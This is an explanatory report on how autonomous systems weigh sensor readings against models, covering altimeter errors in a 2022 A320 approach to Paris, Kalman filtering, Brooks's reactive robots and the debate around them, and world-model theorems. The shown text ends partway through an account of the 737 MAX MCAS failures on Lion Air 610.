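# Relying on Sensor Data or on Models in Autonomous Systems, and How Each Fails

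## What sensors and models contribute to an automated decision

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Aircraft autopilots and driverless cars are both autonomous to some degree. Such a system gets information about its own condition and its surroundings from sensors, which provide readings such as a pressure, a distance or an image, and from models, which provide expectations. For example, an aeroplane that was at 220 ft and descending a few seconds ago is probably below 220 ft now. Designers have to decide how much weight to give each source. Relying entirely on either is dangerous, because a system that acts on readings alone will eventually act on a wrong one, and a system that relies on its model alone can discard a correct reading.

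The state is the actual condition of the system and its surroundings, such as the true altitude. A reading is the value a sensor reports, which may differ from the quantity it is meant to measure. The state estimate is the system's current best value for the state, and may come from readings, a model or both. A decision rule turns the estimate into a command, and motors or control surfaces turn the command into an action.

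### From air pressure to action

A pressure altimeter does not measure height. It measures static pressure, the pressure of the outside air without the effect of the aircraft's own motion, and converts that into a height. The conversion needs an assumption about how pressure falls as one climbs, and altimeters take it from a standard atmosphere. The publisher Taylor & Francis reproduces the U.S. definition of 1976: a "hypothetical vertical distribution of atmospheric temperature, pressure and density" that roughly represents year-round conditions at middle latitudes. Its sea-level pressure is 1013.25 hectopascals (hPa) and its sea-level temperature 15°C. One hectopascal corresponds to about 30 ft of height, according to AeroToolbox's *The Aircraft Altimeter*. Real weather seldom matches these values, so the pilot turns a knob to enter the local sea-level pressure, which a controller or a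 weather broadcast supplies. At low altitude the result is roughly:

indicated altitude ≈ 30 ft × (pressure setting − measured pressure)

The instrument measures only one of the two pressures, and a person supplies the other. The factor of 30 comes from the assumed atmosphere. So even a "sensor-only" altitude depends on a model and an outside input.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Barometric Altimeter Errors and Setting Procedures* lists four sources of error: the instrument, the position of the pressure ports on the aircraft, nonstandard pressure and nonstandard temperature. The last two are differences between the real air and the assumed air, not hardware faults, and in extreme cold they can leave an aircraft well below the altitude on its dial. Calibration cannot remove them. Embry-Riddle's *Altitude Definitions & Measurement* explains that technicians calibrate an altimeter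 against known pressure standards in a controlled environment, such as a vacuum tank. An altimeter can pass that test and still be wrong by hundreds of feet in flight.

The French investigators' report, BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), describes an approach to Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport on 23 May 2022 in which a controller gave the crew a pressure setting of 1011 hPa instead of the correct 1001. The altimeters then showed about 280 ft more than the true altitude. The autopilot was using vertical guidance based on barometric altitude, so it flew parallel to the published descent path but about 280 ft below it, in cloud and heavy rain. The pilots were to climb away at an indicated 802 ft unless they could see the runway. They could not see it and did climb away, but by then the aeroplane was almost on the ground.

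| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Altitude shown, setting 1011 (ft) | Altitude with correct setting, 1001 (ft) | Radio-altimeter height above ground (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1,395 | 1,123 | 837 |
| 1.5 | 919 | 645 | 239 |
| 1.2 | 811 | 537 | 122 |
| 1.0 | 735 | 461 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 679 | 405 | 6 |

No equipment had broken. The captain told investigators that the co-pilot compared altitude with distance at every nautical mile and found the aeroplane on the slope each time. This check could not reveal the error because the altitude it used contained the same error. The BEA also found that neither the aircraft's instruments nor the controllers' tools had a function designed to detect a wrong setting.

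The aeroplane did carry a radio altimeter, which does not depend on the pressure setting. It times an echo from the ground directly below, and its readings were on the cockpit displays from 2,500 ft downwards. But using those readings to check the crew's altimeters also requires a model of the terrain. At 3.1 nautical miles, the crew's altimeters put them 1,000 ft above the airport while the radio altimeter gave 837 ft. The gap was 163 ft, but the real error was over 270 ft. The gap was smaller because the ground at that point is roughly 100 ft lower than the airport, a figure found by subtracting the radio height from the corrected altitude. Without a terrain map, nobody could have told how much of the gap came from altimeter error and how much from the terrain.

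### Why a reading is not yet a state

In *State Estimation*, a textbook chapter on control theory, Li (2026) gives two reasons why engineers estimate a system's state rather than only measuring it with sensors. Sensors have errors and noise, and they often capture only part of the state. Satellite positioning, for instance, gives a vehicle's position but not the direction it is pointing. Li defines estimation as inferring the state from measurements with the help of two models. The system model describes how the state changes over time, and the measurement model describes what reading a given state should produce.

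The measurement model runs in the opposite direction to the inference. Li's example is a robot at position (x, y) that measures its distance r to a landmark at a known position (x_L, y_L):

r = √((x − x_L)² + (y − y_L)²)

The formula calculates distance from position, but the robot has to find the position from the distance, and a single distance fits every point on a circle. The altimeter has a similar problem because the pressure outside the aircraft depends on both its altitude and the sea-level pressure that day, and one reading cannot determine both. Li distinguishes this condition, unobservability, from ordinary uncertainty. A car's speed is uncertain if its speedometer is imperfect, and unobservable if it has no motion sensor. The distinction matters for repairs because a more precise pressure sensor would have given the A320 crew the same 280 ft error.

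A system model's contribution is clearest when no reading is available. Li imagines an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If nothing else is known about it, it could be anywhere. If it is an aeroplane, it is somewhere in east Asia, and if it has been heading west the whole time, it is somewhere around Wuhan. A controller can work without a system model, and Li points out that the most widely used control method, proportional-integral-derivative control, has none. But a controller can hardly do without a measurement model, because even feeding it a reading directly assumes that the reading equals the state.

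### Weighing a reading against a prediction

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an aeroplane was at 220 ft ten seconds ago and descending at 12 ft per second. The system model predicts 100 ft. The altimeter reads 130 ft. The difference between the two, 30 ft, is the residual. The standard way to combine them is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

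K is the gain, a weight between 0 and 1. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive its best value from the variances of the two sources, variance being the average squared size of the random error. Call the variance of the prediction P and that of the reading R. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the new estimate has a variance of (1 − K)²P + K²R. The best K makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − K)P + 2KR = 0, and therefore:

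K = P / (P + R)

If P and R are both 100 in the illustrative case, each source has a typical error of 10 ft. Then K = 100 / 200 = 0.5, and the new estimate is 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 115 ft. Its variance is (1 − K)P = 50, half that of either source.

With K = 1 the estimate becomes 130 ft because the system relies only on its sensor. With K = 0 the system relies only on its model, and the estimate stays at 100 ft whatever the altimeter reads. K approaches these extremes when one variance is far larger than the other. Otherwise, as Pei and colleagues stress, even the less precise source should get some weight because it still carries information. *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) gives an example in which an observation has variance 400 and a second estimate has variance 100. Treating the second estimate as the prediction gives K = 0.2 and a fused variance of 80. The fused value then has about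 a 73% chance of being closer to the truth than the observation alone, so even under ideal conditions it is less accurate about a quarter of the time.

The standard formulation assumes that neither source has a systematic error, but *Do we always need a filter?* calls it rare for both distributions to be unbiased in practice. In the aeroplane example, if the altimeter has a wrong pressure setting and the true altitude is 100 ft, the estimate of 115 ft is 15 ft too high. If a gust that the model left out has lifted the aeroplane to 130 ft, the same estimate is 15 ft too low.

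Repeated readings make this error worse. Suppose the aeroplane now holds level at a true 100 ft while the altimeter continues to show 130 ft, and the filter treats each reading as new evidence. Three updates give estimates of 115, 120 and 122.5 ft, while the computed variance falls from 100 to 50, 33 and 25. The estimate moves towards the wrong value as its computed uncertainty shrinks, because P and R describe random scatter and do not account for a constant offset. No choice of K corrects the measurement model used to produce the reading. In the Paris incident, the wrong setting had already made the reading wrong before it could be weighed against anything else.

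### Three ways a decision goes wrong

The system may accept a false reading, as the A320's vertical guidance did, and road vehicles can make the same error. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, note that the decision-making part of such a vehicle has to treat the "world model", its estimate of the state of its surroundings, as true because it has no other source to check the estimate against. Even a flawless decision algorithm can therefore behave dangerously when the world model is wrong. In their example, an emergency braking system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and causes a collision from behind. They call a significant mismatch between the estimate and the world a Hazardous Internal System State. They limit the term to significant mismatches because every estimate lags the world a little and has limited resolution.

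The system may also reject a true reading, either because K is close to 0 or because a gate (a rule that rejects readings whose residual is too large) has discarded it. In the illustrative case, the aeroplane really is at 130 ft, but its computer keeps using 100 ft. Molloy and McDermid describe a similar failure in camera systems, where a pedestrian is in the image but the recognition software classes that part of the scene as clear road.

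A system can also fail when its estimate is correct but its goal is bad. In a hypothetical case, an autopilot told to hold 3,000 ft could do so exactly, with a perfect altimeter, and still fly into a 3,500 ft ridge. A goal can also be bad because it refers to the sensor reading instead of the actual state.

Distinguishing these errors matters because their remedies conflict. Lowering the gain limits the damage from false readings but makes the system more likely to disregard true ones, and raising it does the reverse. If the goal is bad, changing the gain does not help.

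### Kinds of sensor fault

Engineers commonly classify sensor faults by their effect on the output, regardless of cause, as *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* does. The wrong pressure setting therefore counts as a bias, even though every part worked. Most of the definitions below follow *Failure Detection in Sensors via Variational Autoencoders and Image-Based Feature Representation* (Moreno Haro, Oliveira-Filho and colleagues, 2025).

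- Bias is a constant offset from the true value, typically the result of a calibration error.
- Freezing means that the output stays at one value while the true quantity changes, often after a lost connection or a hardware failure.
- A spike is a sudden, brief jump in the output, for example from electromagnetic interference.
- Saturation occurs when the true quantity goes beyond the sensor's range and the output stays at its upper or lower limit.
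- Blinding is the loss of the view itself, as when dirt covers a camera lens.
- Falsification, or spoofing, means that somebody feeds the sensor a false signal which it accepts as genuine, and *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* therefore wants vehicles to recognise forged satellite signals and switch to another way of finding their position.

Conspicuous sensor faults are often easier to handle than subtle ones. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a 2026 review of vehicle sensors, contrasts a fully blocked camera, which is relatively easy to detect, with a small calibration drift, which produces plausible observations at slightly wrong positions. An altimeter that freezes in level flight even remains correct until the aircraft climbs or descends.

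Real biases can also vary. According to testimony in the Washington Examiner's *Army knew of Black Hawk altitude errors years before DCA crash*, the barometric altimeter of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter can be off by as much as 130 ft, especially at low altitude and high speed or with external fuel tanks. One of these helicopters collided with an airliner over Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) reports that the helicopter's altimeter showed 200 ft, the approved height for that part of the route, and that US investigators counted the faulty altimeter among the contributing factors. A human crew was flying, but an autopilot holding 200 ft on the same instrument would have made the same error.

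### Safe states

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". A stopped train is the usual example. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and going to a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps working because stopping would be dangerous. Stolte and colleagues use "fail-operational" only for systems that keep their full nominal performance. They call a system that continues with reduced performance, such as a car in limp-home mode, "fail-degraded". Some other writers call a system fail-operational even if it provides only a minimal level of service.

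The labels apply to a system together with a particular fault, so a design that is fail-safe against a dead sensor may have no response to a biased one. In the Paris incident, no equipment on board had detected a fault, so there was nothing to trigger a response. An aeroplane on approach also has no equivalent of the stopped train. The closest option is to climb away, which the crew did. They then flew a second approach with 1011 still set, again about 280 ft too low, until they saw the ground from more than 600 ft up and the captain corrected the path by hand.

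## The debate over acting on sensing alone

A controller whose gain is always 1 acts only on its readings and needs no prediction. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a series of papers from 1986 to 1991 that robots should work roughly this way. His opponents held that a machine without a model of its surroundings can do only simple things. The disagreement is partly about the word "model", which can mean a complete map of a building or a single expectation about the next reading.

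### Robots that modelled first

Brooks was reacting to a way of building robots that he called sense-model-plan-act. *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) describes three well-known robots that followed it: Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s; the Cart at Stanford; and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then worked out a path using only the model, and the robot tried to follow it. These robots used the most powerful computers available and still moved "excruciatingly slowly". Most of the computing went into perception and model-building, and little into planning or acting.

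They also needed simple surroundings that rarely changed. Shakey's rooms were bare, with evenly coloured walls, careful lighting and dark baseboards that marked the edge of the floor. This let the robot find the corners of a room and correct the drift in its odometry, the running estimate of its position based on its wheel movements. In some experiments a person secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey could at best discover the change later, if it affected the task. Nothing changed around the Cart except the angle of the sun, but the moving shadows caused errors in its position estimate and made it fail.

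A 1980s project is better evidence because engineers tried both methods on the same task. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded a vehicle meant to follow a paved road in daylight, mainly by camera. The first programs were designed to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but they could not recover an accurate model from the images. Brooks calls some of their results "ludicrously wrong". Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University then dropped the three-dimensional model, picked out the part of the image that was road and steered to stay on it. Both teams' vehicles drove successfully. Brooks advocated this approach, so his account is not neutral. Road following also suits direct sensing because the road is always in view.

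### Layers that connect sensors to motors

Brooks called his alternative the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour of its own. The building block is a finite-state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, explains how a higher layer takes control from a lower one. It can inhibit an output, which blocks the messages on that wire, or it can suppress an input, which blocks the existing message and puts a new one in its place. Either effect lasts two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds in most of his robots. A higher layer must therefore keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it goes silent the layer below takes over again. (Runtime assurance, a safety method, gives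 priority to the simple part of the system instead.)

His first robot, Allen, had three layers.

1. The first layer avoided obstacles. Every sonar echo counted as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. The robot added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction if the sum was large enough. A separate reflex stopped it when something was directly ahead.
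2. The second layer made it wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a random heading, combined this with the obstacle forces and sent the result in place of the first layer's command.
3. The third layer looked for distant places and headed for them. Because the lower layers kept pushing the robot off course, the third layer used odometry to find out where it had really gone and sent corrections.

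For example, an obstacle 1 m to the left pushes with a strength of 1, and another 2 m to the right pushes with a strength of 1/2² = 0.25, so the net push is 0.75 to the right. The calculation doesn't depend on where the obstacles were a second ago, so there is no stored position that can go out of date.

Brooks summed up the idea as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". His robot Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from offices, took this furthest. Its modules did not communicate with each other. A laser-based can finder lined the robot up with a can, the arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert could therefore take a can that a person handed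 to it and retract its arm as usual. Brooks considered it an advantage that the control system did not predict what would happen next, since it could exploit lucky accidents and respond to sudden changes.

This is a good argument against stale models but a weaker one for trusting sensors. Even if the world is its own best model, the robot has only readings of it, and more frequent readings would not have helped the crew at Paris. Brooks did find ways around some unreliable readings. One program for following moving objects used a routine that tracked a patch of the image but often lost it, and another that detected motion but produced a lot of noise. Switching between them when either failed gave reliable results. Among the problems his approach had yet to solve, he also listed how to combine several sources of perceptual information when fusion really is needed.

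### Kirsh's reply

In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991), a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agrees that a great deal of activity needs no planning. He gives jigsaw puzzles as an example. A player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Direct sensing works in such tasks because all the cues are available at the time and no move that looks right locally does irreversible harm later.

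He then lists activities that do not meet these conditions. Some require predicting the behaviour of other agents. Some require a response to things beyond the range of the senses, such as taking precautions against a future danger. Following a new recipe or taking advice requires seeing a situation from another viewpoint. Other tasks require problem-solving, such as working out how much paper will wrap a package. Creative activities, including much of language, are not responses to a stimulus. Making tea is only partly a matter of direct sensing. Pouring and stirring can rely on it, but whoever makes the tea has to know how many guests there are before putting out the cups, and load the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour.

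Kirsh also shows how direct sensing can depend on hidden assumptions. A robot might recognise doors by their top right and bottom left corners. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the type of door doesn't change. The robot doesn't need an explicit model of a door, but the shortcut is only valid in the surroundings the designer chose it for.

Kirsh's argument leaves a gap for safety engineering because he is mainly defending concepts, meaning the ability to recognise and reason about a property that different things share. A Kalman filter has no concepts in this sense, but it does use a model. He also allows that linked finite-state machines might cope with a simple future that depends only on what the robot perceives now. So he makes a strong case that a host needs more than reflexes to serve tea, but says much less about whether a machine needs prediction to hold a set altitude.

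### Learning with and without a model

The same dispute exists in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each position and picks the action with the highest value. A model-based learner instead stores where each action leads and uses that to calculate the best one.

Consider an illustrative task. A robot starts at a junction and has to reach a charger. The left passage takes two moves and the right passage takes four, and every move costs one point. After enough practice, the model-free robot's values at the junction are −2 for left and −4 for right. Halfway along the left passage they are −1 for going forward and −3 for going back. After each move it updates the value of the action it has just taken:

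new value = −1 + best value available in the position it reaches

(This is the method called Q-learning, in its simplest form.)

Now somebody closes a shutter at the end of the left passage. Pushing against it loses the robot a point and leaves it where it was. The first push changes the value of "forward" from −1 to −2, the second to −3 and the third to −4. Going back is now the better option because its value is still −3. But at the junction the stored value of "left" is still −2, so the robot turns round and tries again. If ties go to the old route, it enters the left passage three times and pushes against the shutter five times before it takes the right passage. The model-based robot deletes one connection from its map after the first push, recalculates and leaves. On later trips it turns right immediately.

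The advantage reverses if the passage is open and a faulty touch sensor stops the robot once. The model-free robot lowers the value of "forward" to −2, which is still higher than −3, so it tries again and gets through, losing only one move. The model-based robot deletes the open passage from its model and takes five moves to reach a charger that was one move away. It keeps using the longer route because its planner applies the false reading to every later decision, just as it would a true one. A better design would store a probability that the passage is open and lower it a little after each bump, which has the same effect as a gain below 1.

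### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known general argument for models is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People often quote the title as if it were the theorem.

In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator is one that keeps the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

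H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and H is zero if the outcome is always the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the state, meaning that it always responds to a given state in the same way. This result holds because a regulator that chooses at random between two responses produces a mixture of the outcomes each would give, and a mixture is never more predictable than the more predictable of its two parts. Replacing the random choice with the better fixed response therefore cannot make the outcome less predictable.

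This result is much weaker than the title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the fixed rule could assign the same action to every state. Suppose a tank's level stays the same in all weather as long as a valve is shut. "Always keep the valve shut" is then an optimal regulator, but it contains no information about the weather. Low entropy also does not make an outcome good, since an autopilot that crashes on every flight has a perfectly predictable outcome.

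### Agents that must have learned a model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove something closer to the slogan. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another does not change. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including either-or combinations of such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

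Under these assumptions, somebody who knows only how the agent acts on each goal can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two ways of succeeding. For example, suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent can succeed either by opening it on at most k of ten pushes or by opening it on more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so its choice switches when k reaches 7, and the probability can be estimated from that switch point. If an agent gets such choices right, its policy (its rule for choosing actions) must contain this information, even if nobody designed the agent to have a model.

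With illustrative values of δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the largest possible error is about 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. For a rare event with P = 0.01 and n = 101, it is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself. So an agent can be this competent without having learned whether the event ever happens. This exception matters for safety because accidents often begin with rare events.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the result of their next action. Such an agent's policy can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities. Allen's halt reflex is roughly an example.

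The researchers also trained agents on records of random behaviour in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, then extracted a model from each agent's choices. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect competence, at least in a small artificial world.

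The most important assumption here is that the agent sees the whole state. A vehicle with imperfect sensors does not, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would then have to learn about the hidden parts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that general agents still contain world models when they see only part of the state.

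The earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, is about changed conditions instead of new goals. It shows that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which variables affect which others. The changes include adding a constant to a variable and removing one of the agent's inputs. In this report's terms, these correspond to a biased sensor and a lost one. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To assess these patients well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

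This theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment it is judging. These conditions fit diagnosis better than driving, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks where the decision does affect the environment. The proof also assumes the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that is not told must learn at least as much. But what the agent has learned does not guarantee that it will notice a change. The pilots at Paris, for example, did not know their pressure setting was wrong, though they would have known what to do about it.

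### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Robots today can use either approach. Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot movements. Other robots use a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, so that a planner can compare several before the robot moves. A self-driving car can likewise use a single trained network to steer, or a planner that predicts where other road users will be. Whether the car needs radar as well as cameras is a separate question, because it concerns which readings the system receives rather than how it uses them.

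The two categories are also merging. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" now refers to predictors of how a state changes, video generators, learned simulators, and networks that predict future observations and actions together. These networks, called world-action models, belong in both categories.

Both kinds of robot can fail when conditions change. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a skill learned under one set of conditions may not work after a change of task, environment or body. A robot may recognise a new cup without having learned how to grip it, and a movement that suits one arm may be impossible for another. When a gripper closes and misses the cup, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for the cup, or the movement may have come too late.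 The closed gripper doesn't show which of these happened, or even whether the robot is holding anything, so a present-day Herbert would need more evidence than a closed hand before retracting its arm. Plans can also still become outdated, so a robot that carries out one series of movements while computing the next needs a rule for when new readings should replace the plan.

Tests on trained networks give some support to the claim that a system can learn a model its designers did not build in. Richens and Everitt describe work on a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for board positions unlike any in its training. This did test the network under changed conditions, but Othello has no friction, worn parts or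 noisy sensors. Gao and colleagues treat robustness in physical robots as something to measure rather than assume, which seems right for both designs. An explicit model lets engineers inspect a prediction before the system acts on it, though the prediction can still be wrong. A direct network avoids the planning step, but any model it has learned is harder to check.

### Which parts are compatible

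The disagreement is much smaller than it seems, because Brooks did not reject all representation. He complained that critics thought he did. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with one of his papers, quotes his reply that a robot may contain "representations which are partial models of the world". Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, goes further and argues that Brooks's systems have as much representation as traditional ones, and that he gave up central control rather than representation.

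Brooks's robot Toto supports this reading because it had a map. Each time it recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of its modules was assigned to represent that place and linked to the modules for neighbouring places. The first version could build maps and plan routes. The designers then added expectations about which landmark should come next, which let Toto recover after getting lost. A rough position estimate from its compass made it less likely to confuse similar places. These additions are in effect predictions, and they improved a robot built on Brooks's own principles.

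The theorems are also compatible with much of Brooks's engineering. They show that a sufficiently general agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent consults it or that designers should build it as a separate part. They also allow reflexes that need no model. A robot can combine such reflexes with a model, and Gao and colleagues note that slow planning and fast corrections on contact can coexist as long as their outputs stay consistent. Brooks was unsure about such combinations. He called the two approaches "somewhat complementary" in 1990, but a year later he thought that adding a reactive layer to a reasoning system only postponed running into the reasoning system's limits.

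The 2025 theorem contradicts only his stronger hope, that robots could reach general intelligence without learning to predict the effects of their actions. Achieving long sequences of varied goals requires that knowledge, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

A more basic safety objection applies even to simple machines. A system with no expectations cannot compute a residual. Herbert could therefore never reject a true reading for being surprising, but it also could not detect a false one. If dirt had blocked the infrared beam between its fingers, the hand would have closed even with no object there.

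## Actions triggered by a single sensor

A false signal from its infrared beam would at worst have made Herbert close its gripper on nothing. Acting on one unchecked sensor is far more dangerous when the action moves the tail of an airliner. The difference is in the function's authority, meaning how far, how fast and how often it may move a control without anyone's consent. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic function with a great deal of authority acted on a false reading from one sensor.

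### How MCAS worked

Angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, after which the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two vanes, one on each side of the nose, that turn to line up with the airflow.

Each vane sends its reading to a stall-warning computer, which shakes the pilot's control column when a stall is near. It also sends the reading to an air data computer, which uses the angle to correct the airspeed and altitude on that side's display. A wrong angle can therefore produce a false stall warning, a wrong airspeed and a wrong altitude together, and a pilot may not recognise that they have a single cause.

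The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was the function that failed. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the need for it to the MAX's new, larger engines, which made the aircraft unstable in some critical situations. At a high angle of attack with the flaps up, the nose tended to pitch up. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilot's column moves only the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge. A cockpit indicator shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, from 0 to about 17. A lower number means the stabiliser pushes the nose further down.

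The original version worked as a loop:

1. One of two flight control computers was in charge on each flight. It took the angle of attack from the vane on its own side and ignored the other vane.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
3. When the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back and reset.
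4. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stopped and reset after five seconds. If the angle was still too high, it started again at step 2.

In a real approach to a stall, pushing the nose down reduces the angle of attack, so the loop ends at step 3. But if the vane has a large constant bias, the reading can stay above the threshold after the nose drops. The loop then runs through step 4 for as long as the pilot keeps correcting it.

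Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim after each MCAS command. If they only partly corrected the trim, the commands added up. The FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that every command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. Suppose, for illustration, that the stabiliser starts at 6 units, each command subtracts 2.3 and the pilot adds back 1 after each command. After three rounds, the stabiliser is at 2.1.

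On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the electric motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

### Lion Air 610

The chain of events began with a different sensor. From 26 October 2018, the captain's display on a new Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly showed warning flags instead of speed and altitude. The left vane's sensor had an intermittent break in one of its coils, which made the data invalid. Engineers reset equipment and cleared fault messages several times. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor.

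The replacement sensor read about 21° too high. Unlike the old sensor, it sent a steady signal that the aircraft's computers accepted as valid, so the flags that had made the earlier fault obvious disappeared.

Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had overhauled the replacement sensor a year earlier, and investigators later showed how the error could have arisen there. The company used an angle-measuring instrument with a "relative" mode, which subtracts a fixed offset from every value. The investigators left the instrument in that mode with an arbitrary offset of 25° and calibrated a sensor with it. The sensor was off by 25° but passed its final test, because the instrument was still subtracting the same 25°. Searchers never found the actual sensor, so nobody could examine it to confirm this cause.

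The engineer who installed the sensor in Denpasar had another chance to find the error. He had to move the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and compare the values on a computer, but he did not record the values. The photographs he later supplied as evidence did not support his account, because one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived and others came from a different aircraft. Boeing and US investigators later tried the same test on a sensor with a bias of about 33°, and the test revealed the error immediately.

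That evening another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, trimmed with a hand-operated wheel and landed safely. They reported the disagreement between the speed and altitude displays, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft.

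An alert called AOA DISAGREE could have indicated a problem with the vanes. Boeing meant it to appear on every MAX when the two vanes' readings differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. But the software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

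Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 06:20 on 29 October. The left stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within a minute the captain's altimeter showed 340 ft and the first officer's 570 ft. The first officer asked the controller for their altitude, and the controller answered 900 ft. The controller's screen almost certainly showed a value that the aircraft had transmitted, so this was not an independent check.

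At 06:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, which allowed MCAS to act. Over about ten seconds the stabiliser moved from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. At one point the left vane read 18°, a steep angle of attack, while the right vane read −3° and the true angle was below zero.

The crew retracted the flaps again at 06:25. For the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down every 10 to 20 seconds, and the captain trimmed it back up each time, usually to a trim setting above 5 units. The first officer spent over a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed and read it aloud between calls from air traffic control. The checklist matched the symptoms on the displays but did not deal with the stabiliser. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which the cutout switches are designed to stop.

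At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were shorter, and the stabiliser moved further down with almost every cycle.

| Local time | MCAS nose-down command | Stabiliser afterwards (units) | First officer's nose-up trim | Force on his column (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | – |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 1 s, then 4 s | 65 |
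| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 82 |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 93 |

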